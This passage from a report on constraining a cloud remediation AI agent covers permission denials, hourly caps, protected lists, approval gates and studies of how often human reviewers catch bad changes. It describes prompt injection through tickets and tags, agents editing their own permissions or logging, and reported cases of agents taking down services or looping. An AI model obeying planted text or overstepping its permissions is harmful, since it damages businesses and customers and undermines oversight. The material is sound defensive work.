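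### Actions to deny outright

Leaving a permission out of a role isn't enough, because someone may add it later or attach a second policy that includes it. On AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission granted elsewhere, so the retailer should explicitly deny the agent three kinds of action.

Deletion is the first permission to deny an agent because it is the hardest action to undo. The agent should also be denied permission to turn off deletion protection. Grigorev has since enabled that protection in Terraform and AWS, but he notes that a command can still remove it.

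Changes to identities and their permissions are dangerous because an agent that can edit its own role can remove every other limit. An agent barred from making these changes can't revoke an employee's excessive access directly, so it has to propose that repair in code.

The agent needs to read logs, but it shouldn't be able to alter them or turn off logging. Otherwise, investigators couldn't rely on the logs to find out what caused an accident or whether an attacker had taken over the agent.

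These denials need to sit where the agent can't change them, such as in the service control policies described earlier, rather than in the agent's instructions. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a Google demonstration of this problem, in which a customer with a $149 order tells a refund agent to refund $10,000. A written instruction never to refund more than the order's value might fail, because manipulated text can override it and a model update can change how the agent responds. In Google's design, a fixed check outside the model enforces the transaction limit.

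### A cap and a protected list

The program that carries out closures should also count them. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop with no attacker involved. The agent made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions.

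An hourly cap on closures can limit how many mistakes the agent makes before someone stops it. In the earlier example of 1,000 public resources, 48 of the agent's 86 closures were wrong. Suppose the program allows five closures an hour, in no particular order, and the company notices the first broken services and stops the agent within the first hour. The company should expect about three wrong closures instead of 48. But at that rate, all 86 closures would take more than 17 hours, and an attacker might find some of the 38 accidental exposures first. The agent should therefore start with the resources that hold the most sensitive data, and alert a person when it reaches the cap.

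The cap on the agent's changes should count affected resources instead of commands, because one command can block public access to every bucket in an account. It should also apply to all copies of the agent together. If the agent closes the same resource repeatedly, Terraform may be reopening it at every deployment, so the program should stop and call someone.

Google offers a monitor that looks for similar patterns. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026), it first scans all of an agent's activity for statistical outliers, then has a language model examine the unusual sessions. It covers risks such as endless loops and repeated retries. The product is in private preview. An agent also needs a cap on its actions, because an alert alone does not stop the next one.

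The protected list contains resources that the company has deliberately made public, such as the website-images bucket. The program does not close anything on the list, whatever the agent concludes. Each entry should include the resource's exact identifier, its owner, a link to the approval and a review date. A tag on the resource would be easier to maintain but easier to abuse, because the employee who opened the invoices bucket could tag it as protected. The program must also reject account-wide blocks, because they would close the protected buckets too.

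The list can delay a necessary fix. If someone uploads a customer spreadsheet to the images bucket, the agent can't close the bucket and has to wait for a person. The retailer could reduce the delay by adding a fixed operation that blocks a single file.

### Saving the previous state

Before each closure, the program should save the settings it is about to change. For a bucket, these are the policy, the access control list and the four Block Public Access settings. The program needs to save them first because turning on Block Public Access can hide the original access control list.

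The agent shouldn't be able to edit the saved copy. Grigorev lost his automated backups because they depended on the database they were meant to protect. He now also keeps backups outside the database and Terraform, and a nightly job restores one and runs a query to check that it works. The retailer could likewise regularly close and reopen a test bucket to check that it can undo a closure.

Restoring old settings can cause a second accident. If the agent closes a bucket at noon and an engineer corrects its policy at one, restoring the noon copy at two would bring back the faulty policy. The program should first check that the settings haven't changed since the agent set them. Every reversal also widens access, so the agent shouldn't be able to perform one by itself. The drawback is that a broken checkout page would stay broken until the engineer on call responds.

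### Misleading text in tags, tickets and comments

The tags, tickets and code comments that an agent reads can contain instructions as well as false claims of approval. For example, a ticket might tell the agent to close the shop's website. The person who wrote the ticket may not work for the company, since some ticket systems create tickets from customers' emails. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) reports that attackers can manipulate poorly protected AI systems into using their intended functions against the company that runs them.

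No known defence stops every attempt to control an agent through commands planted in the text it reads. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* acknowledges that instructions to the model can't solve the problem alone and that no detector catches everything. Google therefore scans incoming text, has the model treat documents as information instead of instructions, and uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict where data can go.

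Google's earlier security principles, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, require an agent to distinguish its authorised users' instructions from any other input. A remediation agent should take instructions only from the security team and treat everything else as a claim to check. If a comment mentions an approval, the agent should look for the pull request rather than treat the comment as the approval.

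A second model can also check each action before it happens. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes a Google feature, still in preview, in which a language model compares a proposed action with the user's request and with company rules written in plain language. In Google's example, a finance agent reads a document with a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The check blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

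That check would probably be less useful for a remediation agent, which often has no user making a specific request and may have only a standing instruction to close accidental exposures. If a false ticket convinces the agent that the images bucket is public by accident, closing it would match the instruction, so the check could allow the change. Google also warns that the check's verdicts can vary, and recommends doing a trial run before enforcement and using other controls as well.

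Even if text in a ticket misleads the agent, the program won't delete a database, exceed the cap or close a protected resource, because its limits are fixed and it never reads the ticket. The agent could still close an unprotected resource that the business needs, or leave the invoices bucket open. Leaving the bucket open is harder to catch because the program has no action to check. A fixed rule that reports every public bucket holding customer data, whatever the agent concludes, would reduce that risk.

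### What OpenAI and Google do

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company limits its own coding agent, Codex. Codex works in a sandbox that controls which files it can write and whether it can reach the network. It can contact expected websites but needs approval to contact unfamiliar ones. Rules let it run some commands without approval, including several that only read the settings and logs of a Kubernetes system. Other commands require approval or are blocked. Administrators set requirements that users can't override. Logs record users' prompts, approval decisions, the results of each action and blocked connections.

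Much of this would suit a remediation agent, especially the free use of read-only commands and the limits that users can't change. But a sandbox limits what the agent can do on its own machine, not what its cloud credentials allow. Even in a perfect sandbox, an agent could take the retailer's website offline with one permitted request to AWS. OpenAI also uses a second agent to approve some requests, so an "approval" in its logs doesn't always come from a person.

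Google's controls from November 2026 deal more directly with cloud accounts. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that each agent on Google Cloud gets its own identity, without shared or long-lived keys, and that quotas limit the resources it can use. Customers can require human approval or an extra login step before an agent opens sensitive storage buckets, changes permissions or modifies production infrastructure. Google says that revoking an agent's identity ends its access immediately, but this wouldn't reopen anything the agent had already closed.

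According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*, Google says older interfaces were designed on the assumption that anyone with valid credentials was carrying out a user's wishes. That assumption fails when an agent chooses its own actions, as Kiro allegedly did.

Google also offers a gateway that inspects agents' requests and blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows them. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* explains that the gateway can pass each request to the customer's own service, which can check the request and block it. A company could enforce its cap and protected list there, as long as the agent's credentials work only through the gateway.

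Google has also tightened controls on CodeMender, its agent for repairing software flaws. The agent can now test attacks in an isolated virtual machine, and people check its local file changes and commands, according to Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and none includes data on how often the controls stop a harmful action or block a useful one. Several of the controls also depend on the customer. Google's approval rule for production changes applies only if an administrator configures it, and Kiro's default of asking first did not prevent the Cost Explorer outage.

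## Which actions should wait for a person's approval?

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't stop it from closing a bucket that the business needs. A company can reduce that risk by making the agent wait for a person's approval, but if the exposure is accidental, strangers can keep reading the data in the meantime. Whether the agent should wait depends on how likely the exposure is to be a mistake, how long approval takes, and how much harm a wrong closure or a delayed one would do.

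### Four kinds of approval gate

In a review before merge, a person reads a proposed change to the infrastructure as code before it is added to the main copy. This review suits corrective changes, such as adding authentication to the retailer's API. But the API stays exposed while the pull request waits, unless the agent has already contained it.

After an edit is merged, a reviewer approves the planned deployment, which lists what Terraform is about to create, change or delete in the live account. This second approval is needed because the edit's effect depends on the live state and on Terraform's state file, as Grigorev found when one command deleted his whole platform instead of a few duplicates. The approval should cover only the plan the reviewer saw, which Terraform can save and later apply exactly. If the plan has to change, the pipeline should request approval again.

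A company can also approve a class of actions in advance. The retailer might let the agent block public access up to five times an hour until 31 March, each time to any single bucket that holds customer data, has no approval record and isn't on the protected list. Whoever signs that rule approves closing buckets they have never seen, including some that don't exist yet. The end date and hourly cap limit how long and how quickly a badly written rule can do harm.

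With the last type of approval gate, the agent closes the resource first, and a person then confirms or reverses the closure within a set time. This requires advance approval, because otherwise nobody has authorised the closure. Pleri's stopgap on the production bucket would fit this pattern if a customer had agreed to it beforehand. The company also has to decide what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond in time. Keeping the resource closed protects customer records but prolongs any outage, so the alert should go to another reviewer.

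Fixing one exposure can require several approvals. The agent might contain the API under an approval given in advance, have a colleague review the code before merging it, and then wait for an engineer to approve the deployment.

### Why the author shouldn't be the approver

People who check their own work tend to repeat the assumptions that caused their mistakes, so many companies require someone other than the author to approve a change. This rule is harder to apply when an agent writes the code, because both the agent and the person who asked for the code could count as the author.

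GitHub's Copilot cloud agent edits code and opens pull requests. According to GitHub, the agent can't mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it, and the person who asked for the pull request can't approve it either. Suppose an engineer at the retailer forgets about the website images and tells the agent to make every bucket private. The pull request would look right to that engineer because it does exactly what they asked. Barring the requester from approving also stops one person from using an agent to get around a rule that requires two people.

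The restriction preserves the "Required approvals" setting. If a repository requires no approvals, the requester could presumably merge the agent's work without a colleague looking at it.

A scanner alert often starts a remediation agent, so there may be no person who requested the work. GitHub attributes such an automation's work to the person who created it, and that person can't approve the resulting pull requests. If the retailer's security team has two people and one of them set up the agent, the other would have to review every fix unless someone outside the team can.

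By default, GitHub also holds back workflows, the automated scripts that run on a pull request, until a person with write access reviews the agent's code and clicks a button. Companies often use a workflow to produce the Terraform preview, so the reviewer has to read the code before seeing its predicted effect. That workflow may also hold cloud credentials. An administrator can let workflows run automatically, which saves time but runs the agent's code before anyone has read it.

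These rules apply only to code. When an agent changes live cloud resources directly, there is no pull request to approve, so the company has to separate the roles another way. For example, the small program that carries out closures could reject a confirmation from whoever started the agent.

A second model can help, but it can't replace the human approver. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Schmidt recommends having another model check the first one's output on important work and says many designs lack this step. This check might catch a wrong setting, but it is less likely to catch a conflict with a decision the sales team made in a meeting. A model also has no authority to accept a risk for the company.

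### When closing first costs less than waiting

A short calculation can help a company choose between closing a resource at once and waiting for a review. It needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that the exposure is unintended.
- L is the expected loss for each hour that an unintended exposure stays open.
- w is the number of hours the review takes.
- D is the cost of closing a resource that should have stayed open.

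If the agent waits, the company loses L·w when the exposure is unintended, so the expected cost of waiting is p·L·w. If the agent closes the resource first, the company loses D when the exposure was intended, so the expected cost is (1 − p)·D. The agent should therefore act first when

p·L·w > (1 − p)·D

The table applies this to the retailer, with hypothetical figures throughout. A wrongful closure costs $40,000 in every row.

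| Case | p | L | w | Cost of waiting | Cost of closing first | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices bucket | 0.95 | $2,000 | 6 hours | $11,400 | $2,000 | Close first |
| Website-images bucket | 0.1 | $50 | 6 hours | $30 | $36,000 | Wait |
| Invoices bucket, fast review | 0.95 | $2,000 | 10 minutes | $317 | $2,000 | Wait |
| Invoices bucket, weaker evidence | 0.44 | $2,000 | 6 hours | $5,280 | $22,400 | Wait |

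Cutting the review to ten minutes reverses the answer for the invoices bucket. The two costs are equal when the review takes about 63 minutes, so the same bucket might need a different approval rule at 3 a.m., when reviews may take longer, than at 3 p.m.

The last row uses the earlier example, in which an agent judged 95% of resources correctly but only 44% of its closures were right. A company that set p to 0.95 because the agent is "95% accurate" would close far too many resources. With a six-hour review and the other figures unchanged, closing first is cheaper only if p exceeds 77% for the invoices bucket and 99% for the images bucket.

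### What the calculation assumes

The fast-review result depends on D staying at $40,000 however quickly a person reverses the mistake. That is reasonable if most of the damage happens at once, as when a partner's nightly job fails and can't run again until the next day. But lost sales usually build up by the hour. If a six-hour interruption costs $40,000, a ten-minute one costs about $1,100, and the expected cost of closing first falls to about $56. That is less than $317, so the agent should close the bucket without waiting for review. When D grows in proportion to the review time, w cancels out, and the choice depends only on which error costs more per hour, weighted by its probability.

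The rule also depends on the reviewer always being right. If reviewers catch only a share c of wrongful closures, waiting prevents less harm, and the right-hand side shrinks to c·(1 − p)·D. A company with careless reviewers therefore gets less protection from the same delay.

Losses from a leak usually depend much more on the first few hours of a new exposure than on another six hours after someone has copied the files.

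The rule also assumes that an intended exposure is harmless, but customers' invoices would be just as readable if an employee had published them on purpose. And it assumes that closing an accidental exposure does no harm, even though a customer's link or a partner's program may now depend on that access.

Most importantly, the closure has to be reversible, so a company shouldn't use the rule to justify deletion, however high p is.

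The calculation also covers only one resource at a time. If a misleading tag makes the agent misjudge forty buckets, the company incurs D forty times, so the hourly cap is still necessary.

### Where the AI companies disagree

Amazon has argued publicly for fewer approvals of individual steps. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, attributes Amazon's report on the Cairn campaign to its security chief, CJ Moses. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026), the report led to advice that companies automate their response when a detection is highly reliable and have people supervise the results instead of checking each action. The best argument for this is the speed of the attack, since an approval that took an hour would have come too late to stop Cairn's 11-minute break-in. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop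 AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer also considers people too inconsistent for repeated approvals.

Amazon's advice applies to reliable signs of an attack, where p is close to 1. A public bucket is a weaker signal, because many buckets are public for good reasons. The advice supports closing the invoices bucket immediately but gives little guidance on the API, where the retailer's intentions are unclear. The peer-review rule AWS adopted after the Cost Explorer outage suggests AWS still wants a second person involved in some changes.

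In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that AI examines almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person sees them. OpenAI is connecting more of these alerts to "bounded automated responses", while people remain responsible for the "highest-impact" decisions. Reviewers have limited time, and every minor closure they approve leaves less for a change that could cause an outage. But Brockman doesn't define "bounded" or "highest-impact", and a company would have to define both before copying the policy.

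Brockman also describes asking an AI agent to assess his own website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes. He then told it to fix them, and over the next hour it changed his domain and encryption settings and moved the site from AWS to Cloudflare. One instruction therefore authorised a large class of actions, including a change of hosting provider. That was a reasonable risk for a simple personal site whose owner would suffer the consequences of a mistake. At the retailer, customers would suffer some of the consequences of a similar mistake without having agreed to the risk.

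Anthropic takes different approaches to approval for code fixes and software patches. The product page for *Claude Security*, a tool that finds flaws in code and drafts fixes, states that "Nothing ships without your approval". Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends installing software patches automatically wherever the risk of an outage is acceptable, because "Manual approval steps add delay, and delay is now the primary risk."

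These two positions are consistent if a patch and a new correction carry different risks. The maker of a patch has usually tested it, and other customers may already be running it. A correction written for one company's code has no such history. By the same reasoning, an agent could block public access to an abandoned bucket automatically, but should wait for review before adding a login to the API.

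Anthropic is more cautious than Amazon about containment. It says people should make these decisions during an active incident, while AI models collect evidence and write notes. To avoid delays, it advises companies to settle in advance who can authorise emergency steps, such as taking a service offline, and how quickly. That is good advice for exposures too, since much of a six-hour review may be spent finding the right person. But Anthropic is discussing attacks, where containment can mean shutting down a whole service. It doesn't say whether a person should also decide whether to close a single exposed bucket.

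Google describes agents that analyse alerts, search security data from several suppliers, and present possible mitigations for a person to approve, according to Help Net Security. If the agent supplies the evidence, the likely consequences and a ready-made fix, the reviewer may need only minutes, and in the calculation above a short review can make waiting the better choice. But this works only if a reviewer is available, and ready-made advice can make it easy to click "approve" without checking. Google also says that its automated threat hunts isolate threats in real time, so some of its responses apparently don't wait for approval. The Wiz workflow that blocks public buckets automatically doesn't wait either.

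All four companies sell AI agents or the services that run them. They benefit if customers trust agents to act alone, and if a promise of human control reassures nervous buyers. They base their advice on arguments and experience, not on published comparisons of the harm each approval step prevents with the delay it causes.

### What AWS changed in December 2026

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, a service that checks an agent's actions against rules that people have approved. Many users think constantly waiting for human review defeats the purpose of automation (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). With Greenlight, people mostly approve rules in advance instead of approving individual actions.

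Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how Greenlight restricts an agent. Greenlight denies the agent access to all tools and network destinations by default, and the company chooses which ones to allow. A language model then drafts rules from material such as security standards, written procedures and logs of the agent's past actions. Greenlight uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical logic, to find both rules that conflict and routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach. Before accepting a rule, the company can see which recorded actions the rule would have blocked. Greenlight enforces the approved rules outside the agent, so the agent can't edit them.

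Amazon introduced part of this in December 2025 with a feature called Policy, which let customers write rules in plain language and checked agents' actions against them outside the agent's code. Amazon's example was a rule that blocks refunds above $1,000. VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore* connected that release with automated reasoning too. Greenlight's main additions seem to be drafting rules from a company's own records, searching for conflicts and unintended routes, and previewing what a rule would block.

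AWS also announced IAM for Agents, which gives each agent its own verifiable identity. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* contrasts this with letting an agent work under an employee's permissions, as Kiro reportedly did. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* reports that Garman had written a week earlier that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. But KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* points out that an agent with its own identity still has all the permissions of its role, however broad, and that AWS hadn't yet explained how the new identities relate to existing roles.

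In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, Garman justifies Greenlight by calculating that an agent with a 0.1% chance of error at each step completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. The figure is closer to 37%, and it assumes that errors are independent and that no later step corrects them. Under the same assumptions, an agent that needs 20 steps to investigate one bucket would get them all right 98% of the time. The larger danger is that a remediation agent misjudges whether the company meant the bucket to be public.

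Greenlight can't settle that question. It could enforce a rule that the agent must never turn off Block Public Access, because the requested action shows whether the agent is trying to do so. It couldn't enforce "close only accidental exposures" the same way, because a request to close a bucket doesn't show why the bucket is public. The company could require a search for approval records before each closure, but the search might miss one.

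AWS's Shawn Bice says in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* that Greenlight's proof covers only the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. He is more careful than his colleague Garman, who says there is no chance that an agent can break a specified rule. If the retailer leaves its website-images bucket off the protected list, Greenlight could prove that the agent follows every rule while the agent takes the pictures offline.

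A wrong rule affects every later action, so approving a rule deserves more care than approving a single closure. The person who chose the source material shouldn't be the only one to approve the draft. The same goes for updates, which Greenlight can propose from records of the agent's recent activity. If the agent has been closing a partner's buckets by mistake and nobody has complained, the records may make those closures look normal. Companies should also test the controls themselves, as the Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout told Observer, particularly when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent's software and the security controls.

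### Matching actions to gates

The table below is this report's own synthesis, not a standard or any company's policy. It assumes the permission limits described earlier, including the protected list, the hourly cap and saved settings. A company should change the approval requirements where its own costs or review times favor different ones.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Blast radius | Suitable gate |
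|---|---|---|---|
| Read settings and logs | There is no change to undo | Small, unless the agent leaks what it reads | Approval in advance, through a read-only role |
| Block a bucket that holds customer data and has no approval record | Yes, from the saved settings | Whoever uses that bucket | Containment followed by prompt review |
| Remove a firewall rule that opens an administrative port to everyone | Yes | Staff who connect from outside | Containment followed by prompt review |
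| Make a database private | Usually, though some work may fail in the meantime | Every program that connects from outside | Containment first if logs show no legitimate outside use; otherwise approval by the engineer on call |
| Close a resource on the protected list | Yes, but not the sales lost meanwhile | A website or a partner's service | A person's approval each time, with a person making the change |
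| Block public access across an account | Yes | Every public bucket in the account | A person's approval each time, after a check of all the buckets |
| Add authentication to an API in code | Yes, but undoing it reopens the API | Every app that calls the API | Review before merge, then approval of the planned deployment |
| Deploy a plan that deletes or recreates a resource | Often not | The resource, its data and everything that depends on it | Approval of the planned deployment by someone who knows the resource |
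| Reopen a resource or widen access | The company can close it again, but can't recover copied data | Everyone whose data it holds | A person's approval each time, with a person making the change |
| Change the agent's permissions, limits or logging | Yes, but damage may happen first | Potentially the whole account | Review before merge by someone other than the requester, on a change that a person wrote |
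| Delete data or backups directly | No | Everything that relies on the data | No gate for the agent, which shouldn't have this permission |

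## Does human review catch bad changes?

Human reviewers miss many bad changes, especially when they have many requests to approve that don't show what each change will do. There seems to be no published test of how often people catch a remediation agent's wrong closures or faulty fixes, so the evidence here comes from software development and experiments with other kinds of agents.

### A company that doubled its output

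In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate AI's effect on output, they compared the change in each developer's monthly pull requests after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. The review figures simply compare the whole company over time, so other changes there may have affected them.

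The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| People approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
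| An automated tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests also grew, so the number without a reviewer's written comment roughly quadrupled. The typical reviewer still commented in only about three reviews a month while silent approvals doubled, which suggests that careful attention didn't grow with the workload. However, a reviewer can read a good change carefully and approve it without commenting.

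The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that review still worked. Developers may have labelled mostly safer changes as AI-written, and growth in the total number of pull requests lowers the share that are reverts. Faults that nobody has noticed also don't get reverted. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because the company had loosened the review that decides what gets merged.

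Reverts are a particularly poor measure of missed exposures. Engineers usually revert a change because it broke something, and making a resource public rarely breaks anything. The faulty merge opened the retailer's API to anyone, but the API still worked for every customer, so nobody saw a reason to revert the change.

Public projects show a similar gap between recorded review and human judgement. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 16%. In repositories with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing roughly 30% of each. But about a quarter of their comments on the AI-written ones were commands to an agent, such as to fix an error, compared with under 2% of their comments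 on the human-written ones.

### What people say and what they click

Sonar surveyed 1,149 software professionals in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). While 96% did not completely agree that they trust AI-written code to work correctly, only 48% completely agreed that they always check it before committing it. The 96% includes people who somewhat trust the code, and the 48% is based on people's own reports of how they check their work. In the same survey, 38% said AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's, and 27% said it takes less. Sonar sells code-scanning tools, so it benefits if companies worry about unchecked code.

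Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

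Anthropic's classifier, a model that screens commands automatically, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for replacing most prompts with that classifier, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the test. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live database.

The low catch rate fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, but fatigue and habit would produce the same result. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under deadline pressure.

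Another experiment suggests that reviewers don't ignore code just because they think AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex, but their eye movements didn't show more thorough reading. The researchers didn't measure how many faults participants found, so the extra time may not have helped.

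### Too many requests

Suppose the retailer's agents send one engineer 200 requests a day. Reviewing each one for three minutes would take ten hours. If the engineer has only one hour, each request gets 18 seconds, which is enough time to read a title and click.

Sending more actions to a person can therefore make a company less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers five hundred. Routine requests from the second system use up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous one, even though referring more actions looks safer. The retailer would do better to approve harmless types of action in advance, so the engineer can spend ten minutes on a change that could expose customers' orders.

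Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the gap doesn't measure safety. But it suggests that they will read and challenge a proposal that covers a meaningful amount of work.

### Changes with hidden effects

Extra time won't help reviewers if the request leaves out the important fact. Companies often put shared Terraform settings in a module, a reusable package of code that many projects include by version number. For example, 40 of the retailer's servers might use a module whose version 2.4 opens the remote-login port to every address. An agent's pull request to upgrade the module would change one line, from "2.3" to "2.4". The reviewer would see a routine update, because the text difference doesn't show the port change. The deployment preview would list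 the changed firewall rules, but the reviewer has to open it and know what to look for.

Permission prompts have the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks ordinary, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command.

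People notice defects more easily when the defects cause visible failures. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, a silent defect, or a defect that made the checks fail. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. In a smaller study, *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only 2 participants in 14 coding sessions caught security problems that nobody had pointed out to them. A change that exposes a cloud resource is usually a silent defect, because the code still runs and the tests pass.

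### What a reviewer needs to see

Showing reviewers the consequences of an action seems to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user lets the agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows.

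Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
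| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence had a less certain benefit. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Half the requests were unsafe, far more than a real reviewer would normally see, which may have kept the volunteers more alert.

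For the retailer's API, an informative request might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | What the request shows |
|---|---|
| Change in effective access | Anyone could read customers' orders until the agent blocked all outside access; after this change, logged-in customers can read their own |
| Affected users | 3% of last month's orders came from an old app that can't log in |
| Evidence for the finding | A test order that the agent retrieved without logging in, and the merged change that left out the login |
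| Way to reverse it | Redeploy the previous version, which takes ten minutes and makes the API public again |
| Way to reject it | One click, with the API still contained and the explanation optional until later |

The facts in an approval request should come from cloud settings and logs, because an agent that has misunderstood the API will describe its change wrongly. The request should also list any missing information, such as a partner's traffic logs. Even independent software can miss problems; in a separate test, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to supply their consequence statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

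Evidence works best when the reviewer can check it quickly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A link to the recorded anonymous request and the API's response is therefore more useful than a long argument that the API was open.

Rejecting a request should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people working with AI suggestions were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. If a rejection means filling in a form and attending a meeting, an engineer has a reason to approve. Containing the API first also removes some of the pressure to approve, because the data is safe while the agent writes a better fix.

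### When a review is worth the wait

The catch rate can change whether an agent should wait for approval. In the earlier example of an invoices bucket with weaker evidence, a six-hour wait cost $5,280 in expected leaks, and closing the bucket at once cost $22,400 in expected wrongful closures, so waiting is worthwhile only if reviewers catch at least 24% of the wrongful closures.

If reviewers caught 13.6% of bad changes, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, review would prevent about $3,000 of harm and cost more than it saved. It would prevent about $17,000 if they caught 76%, as volunteers did with the best interface. Neither rate comes from cloud exposures. Reviewers with that interface also rejected 14% of safe requests, and rejecting a safe fix here would leave a real exposure open. A company needs to measure how often its own reviewers catch bad changes and reject safe ones before it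 relies on a calculation like this.

### Testing review with planted faults

The most direct way to measure this is to put faulty changes into the normal queue and count how many of them reviewers reject. The retailer could plant a module update that opens a port, a correction that adds a login to the wrong part of the API, and a request to close the website-images bucket. Reviewers should know that such tests happen but not when. The deployment system must refuse every planted change, even after approval. Anthropic avoided the risk of deploying a planted change by altering only the text of the prompt, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

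The company should also record how many good changes reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted fault. Planted faults should be rare, or reviewers will start to expect them. Planting one a day among 200 requests gives about 20 tests in a month. If reviewers catch 15 of the 20, the measured rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 51% and 91%.

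Testing reviewers repeatedly on the same few faults makes the result look more certain than it is. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) compared AI review methods on eight cases, running each method three times per case. One method found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another found it in 14. If the 24 runs were independent, two equally good methods would show a gap that large only 1.7% of the time. When Kwon accounted for there being only eight cases, the figure rose to 6.25%, above the usual 5% threshold. Similarly, if ten engineers each review the same two planted faults, their twenty reviews are not twenty independent tests.

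### A second model as reviewer

A model can review all 200 requests without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length. That result doesn't show how many of the remaining mistakes a second reviewer would catch.

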